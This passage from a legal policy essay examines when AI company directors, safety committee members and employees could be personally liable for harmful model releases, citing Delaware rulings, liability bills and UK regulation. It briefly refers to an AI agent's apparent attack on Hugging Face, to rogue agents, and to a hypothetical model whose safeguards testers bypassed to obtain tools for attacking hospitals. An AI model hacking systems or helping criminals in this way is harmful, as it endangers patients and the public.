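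The trial began in July 2025, and the parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to appear. The amount, $190 million, became public that November (Claims Journal, 2025). Shareholders had sought at least $7 billion. The court approved the settlement in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that insurers will pay. Meta also agreed to strengthen its privacy oversight and whistleblower protections.

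Because the case settled, no court decided whether Meta's directors acted in bad faith. But it probably got as far as it did because the directors faced an existing legal order rather than just a general worry about privacy. AI companies are under fewer such orders, although OpenAI's memorandum with California could support a similar case if OpenAI's directors knowingly ignored it.

In August 2026 and afterwards, shareholders brought several suits over AI against the leaders of large technology companies:

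- Apple's directors and executives are accused of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop AI services, in a suit that Konnath (2026) described in *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*.
- An Alphabet shareholder sued Sundar Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data. As Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*, the complaint links the risks to $169.6 billion of share buybacks.
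- Oracle's board faces claims in Delaware that it hid the risks of spending billions of dollars on data centres, according to Corso (2026), in *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout Risks*.

None of these suits is about a model that attacked someone or helped a criminal. A November suit against Meta's leaders comes closer because it concerns physical and psychological harm to users, though of social media rather than AI. Berg (2026) reported in *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal* that the suit accuses them of putting profits ahead of protecting children, after Meta reached a $17 billion settlement with state authorities.

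At the start of December 2026, no shareholder was known to have sued the directors of OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX, which owns xAI, over an AI safety failure. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) noted in May that no Delaware court had yet ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk.

The suits that followed the Hugging Face attack have named organisations as defendants. California's attorney general sued OpenAI and its Foundation. Four advocacy groups sued five AI developers and the Foundation, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names no individual director.

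One reason may be that a derivative suit needs a shareholder willing to bring it. OpenAI's investors, employees and nonprofit parent have little to gain from a public fight with its board. Anthropic has had public shareholders only since November. Delaware requires the person suing to have owned shares when the disputed decision was made, so people who bought at the flotation can't sue over releases from the summer. A derivative suit also requires that the company was harmed, and neither company's business had visibly suffered much.

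This could change after the next serious incident. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). If directors received reports on many earlier incidents and did nothing, a shareholder could present each report as a warning they ignored.

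### A release that goes wrong

Suppose a listed AI company in Delaware has nine directors, three of whom form its safety committee. In a report to the committee, staff say that testers got past a new model's safeguards in 31 of 100 attempts and obtained working tools for attacking hospital networks. Staff recommend delaying the release. The committee discusses the report for 40 minutes and approves the release. Six weeks later, criminals use the model to shut down several hospitals, and the company loses $3 billion in settlements, fines and cancelled contracts.

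A shareholder would start by requesting records under section 220 of Delaware's corporate law. Since a change in 2025, shareholders can usually get formal documents, such as minutes and materials the board or its committees received before a decision, but not emails. Those documents would include the safety report and the minutes of the 40-minute meeting.

The shareholder would then have to explain why they, rather than the board, should decide whether the company sues. Delaware courts excuse shareholders from asking the board first if at least half of the current directors could not judge the matter impartially. A director may not be impartial if, for example, they face a substantial likelihood of liability or are too close to someone who does. In *Marchand*, the court doubted the independence of a director who owed his career to the family that ran Blue Bell.

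The three committee members alone are not enough, because half of a nine-member board means at least five directors. The shareholder needs to show that two others also saw the report, or that they depend on someone who faces liability. Oddly, this makes the suit much easier to bring if the committee shared the warning with the whole board than if it kept the warning to itself. In the second case, the other six directors could honestly say that they knew nothing, and the board would probably keep control of the claim against the three committee members.

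The shareholder's complaint must also include specific facts that show bad faith. The approval shows only that the committee took a risk. If an engineer told the members that a new filter would stop the attacks, and they believed him without asking for a second test, that might be gross negligence, but the exculpation clause would protect them. If the minutes instead record a member saying that no fix exists but that the company can't miss its revenue target, the shareholder would have evidence that the members knew about the danger and chose to ignore it.

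Even this might not be enough, because Delaware's courts are reluctant to punish directors for taking business risks. ABC News' *Meta attorneys ask judge to dismiss shareholder suit* reports that Laster discussed at a hearing whether the oversight duty covers business risks or only breaches of the law. He thought that if any business risk could qualify, failing to deal with "a massive child porn problem" might be a good candidate. Failing to deal with a model that helps criminals attack hospitals seems at least as good a candidate.

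The shareholder's case would be much stronger if the release broke the law. Directors may weigh risks, but according to Zurn's 2026 ruling, they may not choose to disobey a clear legal obligation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If this company's framework promised not to release a model that failed the hospital test, the committee knowingly approved a violation of California law. The members might have avoided liability if the framework had only promised to "consider" the result. This gives directors a reason to prefer vague promises, which a legislature could counter by setting some of the tests itself.

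If the suit survived a motion to dismiss, the shareholder would still have to prove at trial what the members knew, that they acted in bad faith, and that their approval caused the company's losses. The members could argue that the criminals would have used a rival's model instead. The parties would probably settle before trial, and the insurers would pay.

Damages in a derivative suit go to the company, not to the hospitals or their patients, so they would be small or zero if a release killed people but cost the company little. In 2024 Laster also rejected a shareholder's argument that Meta's directors should have considered the damage to the wider economy, and held that they owe their duties to shareholders as investors in Meta, according to ABC News' *Judge dismisses Meta shareholder lawsuit claiming that directors' obligations extend beyond company*. Directors of a public benefit corporation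 must also consider the public, but only shareholders can enforce that duty.

### Three changes to the facts

If the company had no safety committee, the shareholder would compare it to Blue Bell and argue that its directors had no system for hearing about dangerous models. The board could answer this without a committee by showing that all nine directors discussed safety at every meeting and that managers had to report serious test failures to them. But if the minutes contain nothing like this, the directors are in a worse position than the committee that read the report and made a bad decision. All nine might also face liability, which would make it easy for the shareholder to take control of the suit.

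If the head of safety systems withheld the report and gave the committee a summary that left out the 31 successful attacks, the members could rely on section 141(e). The claim would then be against the executive, who may owe the oversight duty that Laster recognised in the McDonald's case. Deliberately hiding the attacks would itself be disloyal.

A January 2026 ruling about eXp, a property company, supports this. Shareholders said its chief executive had concealed reports of sexual assault. The court let claims go ahead against him and other directors and officers who had allegedly failed to respond to warnings, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*. So the committee members in the example would avoid liability only if they had no reason to suspect anything. If a tester had emailed one of them to ask why the hospital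 result was missing, that member would have had to follow up.

A court judges each director's conduct separately. Suppose one director on a three-member safety committee voted against a release and wrote to the other two that the safeguards fail, that no fix exists and that the release would break the company's framework. Her letter would be strong evidence in her defense. It would also be strong evidence against the other two, because they could no longer claim to have overlooked these problems.

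Delaware law explicitly lets a director escape liability for unlawful dividends and share buybacks by having an objection entered in the minutes. No such general rule covers a model release, but a director who opposed a decision can hardly have approved it in bad faith. She should also send the letter to the full board, which could still stop the release. If she knew the launch was going ahead and did nothing further for weeks, that would weaken her position.

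### The records that a committee creates

A safety committee creates records that shareholders can use as evidence against its members. The reports it requests describe safety problems, and its minutes may show that members discussed the worst finding only briefly. Without a committee, a shareholder would have fewer documents to quote and might find it harder to show that any director knew about a particular danger.

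The 2021 Boeing ruling is a good reason for lawyers not to advise directors to ask for less in writing. Shareholders had obtained the company's records, and where those records showed no discussion of safety, the court could assume that there had been none. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) quoted this part of the opinion as a warning to boards. The 2025 change to section 220 is another reason, because a judge can order a company that has no minutes to produce the closest equivalent, which may mean emails that the directors would rather have kept private.

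The 2026 Boeing ruling strengthens the case for keeping records. The shareholders had a huge file to search for warnings, but Zurn refused to treat the "volume and depth" of Boeing's reporting as evidence of disloyalty. Directors therefore have a weaker defence without a committee, because shareholders can claim they never tried to oversee safety. That claim succeeded against Blue Bell's board at the first stage.

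But extensive records protect directors only if they show that the directors dealt with what they read. In the hospital example, the committee would be far safer if its minutes recorded that the members had read the finding, asked for a second test of the filter, and seen the number of successful attacks fall from 31 to one. If the committee files alarming reports and moves on to the next item, a shareholder can use those reports to prove that the members knew about the problem, and the members have no record of trying to fix it.

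### Directors of a charity

Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee owe their duties of care and loyalty to the OpenAI Foundation and its mission. A charity has no shareholders to bring a derivative suit, so the only likely plaintiffs over a breach are the attorney general and the charity itself, if its board decides to sue.

Delaware lets a charity's charter free its directors from liability for carelessness, and the charity can indemnify and insure them. A 1997 federal law also protects volunteers, including directors, against outsiders' claims of ordinary carelessness. It doesn't protect them against claims of gross negligence or suits by the charity, and directors who take a salary don't qualify.

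Charity directors have occasionally had to pay. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a $2.25 million award against directors and officers of a bankrupt nonprofit nursing home in Pittsburgh. The directors had kept an administrator in her job despite clear signs that she wasn't doing it, and the home's creditors sued over the losses. The court applied Pennsylvania law. Delaware has few comparable rulings, so it's hard to predict how Delaware courts would treat a charity committee that approved a dangerous model.

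Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, is not a director of OpenAI's company, so its shareholders would have difficulty suing him for breaching a director's duties, even if his committee approved the release that caused their loss. Committee members who sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company lack this protection. As a large shareholder, the Foundation could in theory sue the company's directors, but most of its directors are also company directors and would have to vote to sue themselves.

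This leaves the attorneys general of Delaware and California as the most likely people to act against the SSC's members. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice, which the attorney general leads, served a subpoena on OpenAI a year after approving its restructuring. A subpoena only demands information, and no attorney general has accused an SSC member of neglecting the mission.

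### Employees on a staff committee

The oversight duty in the McDonald's case doesn't apply to most employees, such as researchers on a staff group like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because they are neither directors nor officers. They owe their employer ordinary loyalty and care in doing their jobs, and a company whose researcher misjudges a test is much more likely to dismiss her than to sue her.

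It can be hard to tell whether someone is an employee or an officer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has "officer" in the title and the authority to approve releases, but a court would look at how the company appointed the person and what powers came with the job. If the holder counts as an officer, they may owe the oversight duty in their area. An exculpation clause still might not protect them, since section 102(b)(7) covers only certain senior officers, such as the chief executive, the finance chief and the most highly paid executives whom the company names in public filings.

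Employees in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, also have a protection that directors don't get automatically. Section 2802 of the state's Labor Code requires employers to reimburse employees for necessary expenses and losses that result directly from doing their jobs. If a hospital sued a researcher for recommending the release in the example, the company would have to cover her reasonable legal costs and normally any damages too. Employees can't waive this right, whereas Delaware's section 145 mostly lets the company choose whether to reimburse.

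An employee has no right to reimbursement for the consequences of following an instruction she believed to be unlawful. California courts have also read section 2802 to cover claims by outsiders but not suits by the employer. A researcher whose manager presses her to sign off on a release should therefore put any legal doubts in writing first, and refuse to sign if nobody resolves them.

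## When can regulators, prosecutors and victims reach individuals?

The business judgment rule and exculpation clauses protect directors against claims by their own company and its shareholders, but not against patients, prosecutors or regulators. A safety committee member could therefore owe damages to a stranger or face a criminal charge even if Delaware's courts would never order them to compensate the company. Both outcomes are rare. Victims usually find it easier to sue the company, and no American statute makes it a crime simply to release a dangerous model, so prosecutors would have to find another offence to charge.

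### Suits by victims

Someone who takes part in a wrong is liable for it even when acting for a company. If a careless delivery driver runs someone over, the victim can sue the driver as well as the employer. The same rule covers an executive who ordered or approved a harmful act. But a director or officer isn't liable to outsiders just because the company harmed them.

California's Supreme Court applied this rule to a board in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). A resident of a Los Angeles housing complex had put up outside lights after a wave of crime, and the association's directors ordered her to stop using them. She switched off the power, and that night an intruder attacked and robbed her. The court let her sue the directors individually for negligence.

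Under that ruling, a director may be liable for authorising or joining in the harmful conduct, or for carelessly failing to act on a hazard under the board's control that the director knew or should have known about. The victim must also show that a sensible person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

A committee member who reads that a model's safeguards fail and votes to release it anyway has probably taken part in the wrongdoing, while one who votes against the release has not. The position of a member who misses the meeting is less clear. Delaware's courts have distinguished active wrongdoing from a failure to act, but California's test could reach an absent member who knew about the danger and could have stopped it. A veto increases that risk because it gives the committee control over the hazard. Members of an advisory committee can argue that management made the decision.

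California's rule could apply to a Delaware company. Delaware law governs what directors owe their company, but when someone outside the company sues over an injury, courts often apply the law of the place where the injury occurred.

One pending lawsuit already seeks to hold individuals liable for harm to a user because they approved a release. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. They also sued Altman and up to ten unidentified employees, whom they accuse of taking part in decisions to cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o before its release in May 2024. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death.

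Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and Altman under consumer protection law, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). He wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless a third party has approved the safeguards. Both suits name the chief executive, who is an obvious target because he has the final say over releases. Members of a safety committee would be more obvious targets if the committee had the final say.

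### Duty and causation

According to *Panel* (Keith, 2026), which reports on a discussion of rogue AI agents, a victim must show four things to win a negligence claim. These are a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. A patient injured when criminals used a model to shut down a hospital would have trouble showing most of these.

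People generally have no duty to protect strangers from criminals. Courts are more willing to impose one on someone who made the crime more likely, but it is unsettled whether someone who votes on a model's release owes a duty to everyone the model might harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points to nuclear power, where an operator with inadequate security remains liable for damage done by third parties. It argues that AI companies should bear the same responsibility, but its argument does not cover individual reviewers.

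The patient must also show that the committee was careless, although there is no agreed standard for a careful release decision. The members might argue that other laboratories run the same tests and accept the same results, which would help them but would not be a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not fitting a working radio receiver, even though few tugs had one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a committee could be careless for skipping a cheap test that no other company ran. A court can also treat voluntary standards as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

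The hospital may have a weaker claim than its patient. Courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses. In 2019, for instance, California's Supreme Court rejected lost-income claims from businesses near a huge gas leak in Los Angeles because the leak hadn't injured their owners or damaged their property.

Causation is probably the hardest part. The committee members could point to rival models, as they could in a shareholder's suit, and could also argue that the criminals' own decision was the real cause of the harm. But a foreseeable crime doesn't necessarily break the causal link, and the committee's file may prove that the crime was foreseeable. A staff report warning that a model could help people attack hospitals is very good evidence for a patient whose hospital was attacked.

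Under California's AB 316 law, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid a civil claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* noted that the law leaves other defences in place, including those based on causation and foreseeability.

Courts are also beginning to treat AI systems as products, which makes the company easier to sue. As Dickinson Wright noted, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed in 2025 against Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service. In many product claims, the victim must prove a defect but not carelessness. Victims can usually bring these claims against the businesses that make and sell a product but not against their directors, so they have less reason to pursue a committee member.

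An individual's savings would cover little of the damage from a disaster anyway. The panel that Keith covered discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Kierans and colleagues say the advantage is quick payment to victims, but the Act also caps liability, and damage can exceed the cap. If the aim is compensation, insurance that the company must buy would achieve far more than suits against three or four part-time directors.

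### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

American prosecutors can sometimes convict an executive who neither committed a violation nor knew about it. They use the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which comes from food and drug law.

Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo, New York, that repackaged drugs and sold them under its own label. Some of the drugs it shipped were mislabelled or weaker than they should have been. A jury convicted Dotterweich but not the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four and held that the statute reached anyone with a "responsible share" in the illegal shipment.

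The court explained what that meant in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats and mice in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He asked his staff to deal with the problem, but inspectors found rodents again a few months later. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

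After *Park*, the prosecution has to prove three things:

1. The company violated a statute to which the doctrine applies.
2. The defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it.
3. He failed to do so.

A defendant can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation even with great care. Park couldn't use this defence just by showing that he had delegated the problem to people he trusted, because he already had reason to know that they weren't solving it.

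The second element is crucial for a safety committee. Members who can only advise have no authority to prevent a release, so the doctrine should not reach them. A veto would give them that authority. If releasing a certain kind of model became a crime, members with a veto could be guilty of failing to prevent it, even if nobody had shown them the test result that made the release illegal. The chief executive would be exposed with or without the committee's veto, as long as he could still stop a release himself.

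This is still partly a prediction, because prosecutors have mostly used the doctrine against people who ran the business. A court might hesitate to extend it to outside directors who met only a few times a year.

The committee's voting rule would also affect members' personal liability. If any one member can block a release, each of them has the power to prevent it. If the majority decides, a member who opposed a release and was outvoted can argue that she could not have stopped it.

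A member who never objected is in a weaker position. In the early 1980s, the managers of a German company that made leather spray met to discuss reports that users had serious breathing problems. They decided against a recall, and more people fell ill. In 1990, Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the managers' convictions for causing bodily harm. No manager could escape liability by arguing that the others would have outvoted him, because each had a duty to do what he could to bring about a recall. The court also accepted that the spray had caused the illnesses, although scientists never identified the harmful ingredient. German law doesn't bind American courts, but they could easily face the same argument about a unanimous vote.

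People have occasionally gone to prison under the American doctrine. In 2010, eggs from Quality Egg, an Iowa company, caused a salmonella outbreak that may have made 56,000 people ill. The company's owner, Jack DeCoster, and its chief operating officer, his son Peter, pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and a judge sentenced each to three months in prison. They appealed the sentences, arguing that they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one. One judge in the majority wrote that the doctrine punished negligence, not merely holding a senior job. The trial judge had found that the DeCosters knew or should have known about the dirty conditions on their farms.

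Losing a career can be a heavier penalty for an executive than the fine. In 2007, three executives of Purdue Frederick, part of the group that made the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty under the doctrine to misbranding the drug. They gave up $34.5 million between them. The government then barred them from federal health programmes for 12 years, though a court later told it to reconsider the length of the ban.

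### The missing offence

The doctrine only identifies who is responsible for an offence, so another law has to create the offence. Food, drug and pollution laws contain many offences that don't require the defendant to know about the violation, but AI law has almost none. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose civil penalties on companies. Some state courts have used the doctrine for civil penalties, mostly in pollution cases. An attorney general could try the same approach with an AI law, but the result would be hard to predict.

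Prosecutors might look to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) pointed to a provision on recklessness that could expose a company to liability if it switched off a model's guardrails but left the model connected to the outside world. However, the provision requires someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows. OpenAI's staff may have been reckless before the attack on Hugging Face, but that doesn't mean any of them intended a break-in.

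*AI Gone Rogue* also noted that hacking victims can sue under the same act. But the act rules out civil claims for negligently designed software, and a developer would probably describe a badly controlled agent that way.

Mondaq's *Agentic AI And The Looming Problem Of Criminal Scienter* predicts that the lack of a guilty mind will push prosecutors towards civil statutes until legislatures act. There is a good reason not to fill the gap by treating the model's intention as the developer's. Developers can't foresee everything a capable agent will do, and even a careful company could then be guilty of an attack it had taken every reasonable step to prevent.

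The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development, could create an underlying offence. WLRN reported that the bill allows civil or criminal penalties for companies that don't comply. If the final text made defying a suspension a crime, members of a committee that could halt the work but let it continue might be personally liable. They would be answerable for ignoring a clear order, which is fairer than punishing them for a mistaken forecast about a model.

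### Britain's senior managers

British regulators can punish careless bank managers without prosecuting them. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators found it hard to penalise the leaders of failed banks, partly because committees had made many decisions and nobody could say who was responsible. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms.

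People in a bank's most senior jobs need a regulator's approval before they start. Each has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person must answer for, and the bank keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator looks up who was responsible for that part of the business. It can then fine or ban that manager if it proves that they didn't take the steps that a person in that job could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped the idea before it took effect.

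To judge what was reasonable, regulators consider what the manager knew or should have known, how carefully the manager delegated, and whether they acted when a problem appeared. A manager can be wrong without being liable, but ordinary carelessness can be enough for liability, which makes this test much easier to fail than Delaware's oversight duty.

At large banks, the chairs of the board's risk and audit committees count as senior managers, but the other outside directors on those committees generally don't. A similar rule at OpenAI would cover Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, and leave out most of its other members. The rule would be easy to apply, but the chair could be outvoted and then have to explain a decision he opposed.

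The most relevant case for AI companies involves a software launch. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system. The system failed, many customers couldn't reach their accounts, and the bank took until December to return to normal. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In April 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined Carlos Abarca, who was TSB's chief information officer during the move, £81,620. He hadn't ensured that TSB got adequate assurance that its main supplier was ready to run the new system. The fine would have been £116,600 if he hadn't agreed to settle.

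A safety committee that relied on management's assurances could make the same mistake. The regulator didn't need to show that Abarca was dishonest or meant to harm customers. He also had to pay the fine himself, because British financial rules forbid firms to cover regulatory fines imposed on their managers and forbid insurance against them.

Abarca appears to have been only the second senior manager fined under the regime, which was then seven years old. The first was Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, whom regulators fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Staley had acted deliberately, so Abarca's case is better evidence of how the regime treats poor supervision. Regulators have fined a few more senior managers since, but the chance of a fine remains very small.

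A harsher British law, which nobody is known to have used, allows up to seven years in prison for a senior manager of a bank who takes or agrees to a decision that causes the bank to fail. The prosecution must prove that the manager knew of the risk and that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. A crime of approving a disastrous AI release would closely resemble this one, and prosecutors would have similar trouble proving that one person's vote caused the disaster.

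When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in December 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. That is encouraging, but the firms were answering their regulator about its own rules, and the survey couldn't measure how many bad decisions the regime had prevented. The statements of responsibilities may have helped even without many fines, because managers who have signed a list of their responsibilities can less easily assume that a problem belongs to someone else.

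In July 2025 the Treasury proposed changes intended to halve the regime's burden on firms. Fewer jobs would need approval in advance, regulators would have two months instead of three to decide applications, and the certification rules would be taken out of statute. Those rules make firms check each year that less senior staff are fit for jobs in which they could do serious harm. The proposals kept the reasonable steps test, so the complaints were mostly about paperwork and delay, not about the principle that a named manager should answer for careless supervision.

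### Two security chiefs

Chief information security officers have the technology job most like an AI safety reviewer's. They judge risks few colleagues understand, and they often depend on other executives to fix what they find. Two American cases against security chiefs had very different results.

In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security over an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, had testified to the commission days before he heard about the new breach, and he didn't tell the commission about it. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report bugs, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the investigation and of concealing a crime. The judge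 sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025.

The case against Timothy Brown, who led security work at SolarWinds, was about the company's public claims. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds software that about 18,000 customers downloaded. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Brown and the company, accusing them of misleading investors about security weaknesses that staff had discussed internally. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claim that poor cybersecurity broke the rules on internal accounting controls. He let the SEC continue with a fraud claim over a statement on the company's website, which described stronger passwords and access controls than SolarWinds allegedly had. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025.

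Neither Sullivan's case nor Brown's makes it an offence to misjudge a security risk. Sullivan was not convicted of letting hackers in, and the surviving part of the case against Brown concerned an allegedly false statement. A safety reviewer who honestly approves a model that later causes harm is in a much better position than one who hides a failed test from an investigator. Several investigations of OpenAI are open, so anyone there who altered minutes or withheld a report that an investigator had demanded could face the same kind of charge as Sullivan.

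The distinction also makes sense for new laws. Courts are used to deciding whether a person lied or hid a document, and anyone can avoid the offence by telling the truth. Courts would find it harder to judge a decision to release a model, because the warning looks obvious once something has gone wrong.

California already has a law of this kind for dangerous products. Since 1991, a manager who knows of a serious concealed danger has generally had 15 days to report it to the state's workplace safety agency and warn affected employees, or less if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. A manager who knowingly fails to do this can go to prison for up to three years. The law defines managers partly by their authority over a product's safety or testing, a definition that fits members of a committee with a veto quite well. But the law applies only to dangers that an existing regulator has authority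 over, so it may not cover most risks from AI models.

### Three AI proposals

Three proposals from 2026 would change who is liable for harm from AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, and MeriTalk described its main terms. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises a bill to prohibit the most capable systems. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would instead have protected developers.

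| Proposal | Whom it covers | State of mind | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawley-Murphy** | Operators and developers of AI agents | Operators: knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers: knowing, or having reason to know, that an agent can hack, and lacking reasonable safeguards | Criminal liability for both, civil liability for developers, and suits by federal and state attorneys general to stop violations |
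| **Sanders-Casar** | Any person or entity | The summary does not specify one | Up to 20 years in prison for people, and forced dissolution for companies |
| **Illinois SB 3444** | A "person or organization" that trained a frontier model or began its training | Protection is lost if the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly | No liability for the largest disasters if the developer meets the conditions |

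The Hawley-Murphy bill would remove much of the difficulty of proving intent under the present hacking law. A developer could be guilty if it had reason to know what its agent could do and didn't take reasonable precautions. This standard is broader than the one Hawley had outlined shortly before, which, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, would have let prosecutors charge companies that "know" their agents are capable of crime. A company whose safety committee had received the results of a hacking test would meet either standard, so the argument in court would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable.

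Murphy said the bill would make the heads of large AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". The terms MeriTalk described concern operators and developers and don't single out safety committee members. A prosecutor would have to show that a member personally counted as a developer, helped to commit the offence or was a responsible officer. A veto would strengthen the argument that a member was a responsible officer, but that argument might still fail because courts are less willing to convict people without a guilty mind when the sentence could be long.

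The bill was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright wrote about it in November. Another of Hawley's bills, the GUARD Act, has got further and passed committee. It would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to hurt themselves, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The penalties would not apply to the people who approved the chatbot.

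The Sanders-Casar bill could reach a committee member more directly, since it would punish "any person" who attempted to violate or get around its bans. Holding a veto would not protect a member who wrongly allowed the release of a forbidden model. Members could find it hard to tell which models are forbidden, because the bill covers systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Competent experts could disagree about whether a particular model fits that description, and 20 years is a very long sentence for misjudging it. The bill would be considerably fairer if it required that the person knew the model was covered.

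Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill on September 3. In mid-September, WLRN still listed the bill as not formally introduced.

Illinois' SB 3444, by contrast, would shield AI developers from liability for some disasters, and OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill covered "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model doing on its own what would be a crime for a human. A developer would not be liable for these harms if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before the release and published a report on the model's tests. It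 could also qualify by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

These conditions would have rewarded companies for writing down their procedures, but the bill set no minimum safety standard for models. A company could have followed a weak protocol and kept its protection unless the victims proved recklessness, and they would have needed the committee's records to do that.

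The wording might also have protected the company but left its reviewers exposed. A part-time director who votes on a release has not obviously "trained" a model or "initiated the training" of one, so she might not count as a developer. If a model caused a disaster, the victims could have lost their claim against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars but kept a negligence claim against her. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and a court might have found a way around it. Still, any law that limits a developer's liability should state whether directors, officers and employees share the protection.

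The Illinois Senate never voted on the bill. After several deadline extensions, it went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

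## Would personal liability lead to better decisions?

Personal liability would give members of a safety committee a reason to read the evidence carefully, but it wouldn't necessarily lead them to approve the releases that are good for the public and refuse the others. A member who thinks about her own money weighs her own possible gains and losses, which can be very different from the public's.

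### One member's vote

Suppose a model would bring society $1 billion of benefits but might cause a disaster costing $100 billion. Releasing it is right for society if the chance of a disaster is below 1%, because that chance multiplied by the cost is then less than the benefit.

A committee member owns shares that would gain $10,000 from the release. After a disaster, she would have a 50% chance of having to pay $5 million, which is everything she owns. If the risk of a disaster is 0.4%, her expected loss is 0.4% × 50% × $5 million, or $10,000, the same as her gain. She therefore approves the release only if the risk is below 0.4%.

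In general, approval is worthwhile for society if the probability of harm is below the benefit divided by the harm. For a committee member, the limit is her gain from approving divided by the product of her possible loss and the chance that she has to pay it if harm occurs. Nothing ensures that these two limits are equal.

| Member | Personal loss at stake | Approves if the risk is | Costliest mistake, in expected value |
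|---|---|---|---|
| **Owns shares, no insurance** | $5 million | Below 0.4% | Refuses a release worth about $600 million to society |
| **Owns shares, insured** | $50,000 | Below 40% | Approves a release that costs society about $39 billion |
| **Owns no shares** | Any amount | Zero | Refuses a release worth almost $1 billion |

On these figures, too much caution costs far less than too little because the possible harm is a hundred times the benefit. If the harm were $2 billion, society's limit would be 50%. The insured member would then be roughly right, and the uninsured one would refuse almost every worthwhile release.

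When a committee member sells her shares, she removes a conflict of interest but also loses her only financial reason to approve anything.

A legislature could try to set the penalty so that the member's limit matches society's. In the original example, a $2 million penalty would achieve this. But if the possible harm is $1 trillion, society's limit falls to 0.1%, and the member would need to have $20 million at stake. She has only $5 million, so her limit stays at 0.4%. With everything she owns at stake, she is too cautious when the possible harm is below $250 billion and not cautious enough above that. The legislature can reduce the penalty for smaller harms, but it can't take money she doesn't have, so financial liability falls furthest short for the largest harms.

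Real members also care about their reputations and about other people, and nobody can measure the risk of a new model precisely enough to tell 0.4% from 1%. The arithmetic shows only the direction of a member's financial incentive, so it doesn't predict how she would vote.

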